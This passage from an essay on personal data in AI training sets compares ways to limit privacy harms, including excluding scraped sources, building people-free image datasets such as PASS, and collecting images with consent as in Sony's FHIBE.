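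Developers and their allies reply that useful models need enormous amounts of varied text and pictures, which nobody could collect by asking each person for permission. Industry groups add that Europe will fall behind if its rules are unclear. On this view, the harm comes from personal data in a model's output, so developers can handle it afterwards with filters, tests and removal requests. The Cologne ruling and evidence that models memorise only a small part of their training data give this argument some support.

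The two sides mainly disagree about whether collecting personal data is itself a harm or whether harm happens only when someone sees the data. If harm happens only when someone sees the data, a developer that prevents leaks has dealt with most of the problem. Solove and Hartzog think collection itself is a harm, and Switzerland's highest court accepted this for photographs. On that view, no output filter can justify the collection.

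The case for dealing with risks later also depends on being able to do so. The EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Researchers have recovered details that unlearning had seemed to remove, and deleting a row from CommonPool does not delete it from the copies that others already hold. So even someone who considers most scraping acceptable has good reason to leave out the most harmful material at the start.

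The claim that developers need the data is also too general. A model may need millions of ordinary web pages to learn a language, and it needs some facts about real people, but it does not need anyone's social security number. Developers could test how much they need by removing one type of source at a time and measuring how much performance drops, as Yang and colleagues did for faces.

### Leaving out whole sources

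Excluding a source means not copying a website at all. The EDPB's draft recommends this for sites that children mainly use, sites that structurally contain sensitive information and pages that require a login. It also suggests leaving out directories where anyone can look up a person's address, because the people listed may not realise how easily they can be found.

CommonPool shows how effective it can be to exclude whole sources. Most of the résumés that Hong's team traced to real people came from Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, so the curators could have kept those résumés out by skipping three companies' servers, with no need to detect them. A résumé detector would have had to read the text in billions of pictures, and would have missed some résumés.

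Excluding those servers also removes everything else on them, including recipes, drawings, lecture slides and photographs of furniture. Excluding sites by subject can also remove useful material. A developer that drops health forums leaves out many intimate disclosures, but its model will be less able to describe what it is like to live with a disease. The loss could be greatest for languages with few websites, since one forum may hold a large share of the online text in them.

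Hinfey, the legal officer of the scraping company Zyte, argues in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that the EDPB's draft guidelines would turn robots.txt, a 30-year-old technical standard, into a legal barrier, disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has an obvious interest, but part of the objection is sound. The host decides what the file contains, and the user may want something else. A large platform that trains on its users' posts, as Meta does, could also shut out other developers. The guidelines do not cover a company's use of its own data, though the rest of the GDPR does.

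### Pictures without people

Another option is to keep the sources and drop the pictures that show people. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues tried this in *PASS* (2021), a dataset of about 1.4 million pictures from the photo site Flickr, all under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Software removed pictures in which it detected people, and human annotators checked the rest.

The researchers used PASS to pretrain image-recognition networks. In this first stage, a network learns general features such as edges, textures and shapes without labels. The researchers then trained the networks further on specific tasks. The networks performed about as well as networks pretrained on ImageNet, which is about the same size and contains many people. This was true even for estimating the position of people's limbs.

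That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the networks still saw people in the later stage, which used a separate and much smaller set of photographs. A developer that works this way needs pictures of people only for tasks that involve them, and might be able to ask everyone in a set that small for permission.

PASS has no labels, so its creators acknowledge that it cannot replace ImageNet as a test of how well software names objects. It is also about 9,000 times smaller than CommonPool. An image generator trained only on PASS could not draw a person, and would have little training data on things that rarely appear without one, such as wedding dresses or a goalkeeper's dive.

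CommonPool's curators could easily have applied the same idea. Their detector marked a face in about a quarter of the images. If they had dropped those rows instead of blurring the faces, about 9.6 billion would have remained, still far more than LAION-5B contains. Dropping a row also removes the caption, the link and the location data, which blurring leaves in place. Images with faces that the detector missed would have stayed, as would images of people photographed from behind. The curators would also have lost some harmless pictures, because the detector sometimes mistook cartoons and other things for real faces.

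### Asking and paying people

Sony's AI research division released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. The dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all collected with consent. Participants were told how Sony would use the pictures, were paid, and can withdraw their consent later.

Withdrawal can work because Sony knows who is in each picture. It doesn't have to search billions of files for a face, and participants already know they are in the dataset. Copies that other researchers have downloaded remain a problem, though a small number of known users is easier to contact than the unknown holders of CommonPool.

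Participants also described themselves, including their age, ancestry and pronouns. This makes FHIBE useful for its purpose of checking whether software works equally well for different groups. Hong's team had to rely on another program's guesses when it compared the ages of people whose faces CommonPool's detector had missed. A curator could use FHIBE to measure such differences directly before choosing a face detector.

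FHIBE is a test set, far too small to train a large model. CommonPool has 1.2 million times as many images. Scraping avoids the cost of recruiting and paying people, recording their consent and checking the pictures. At an assumed $10 per picture, well below what careful collection may cost, a dataset the size of CommonPool collected with consent would cost $128 billion. A million pictures would cost $10 million at the same rate, which a large developer could afford.

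Collecting pictures by consent also changes what they show, because people who have agreed to take part tend to pose and rarely submit the crowded or badly lit scenes in which detectors fail. Payment may attract mainly people who need the money, which would make their consent less free than it appears from the signed form.

Licensed photo libraries fall between the two extremes. Adobe trained its image generator Firefly largely on its own stock library, which requires photographers to have a signed release from anyone recognisable. The library holds far more pictures than Sony could commission, but many of the people in them signed before image generators existed. They agreed to appear in advertisements and brochures, and probably did not expect a model to be trained on pictures of them.
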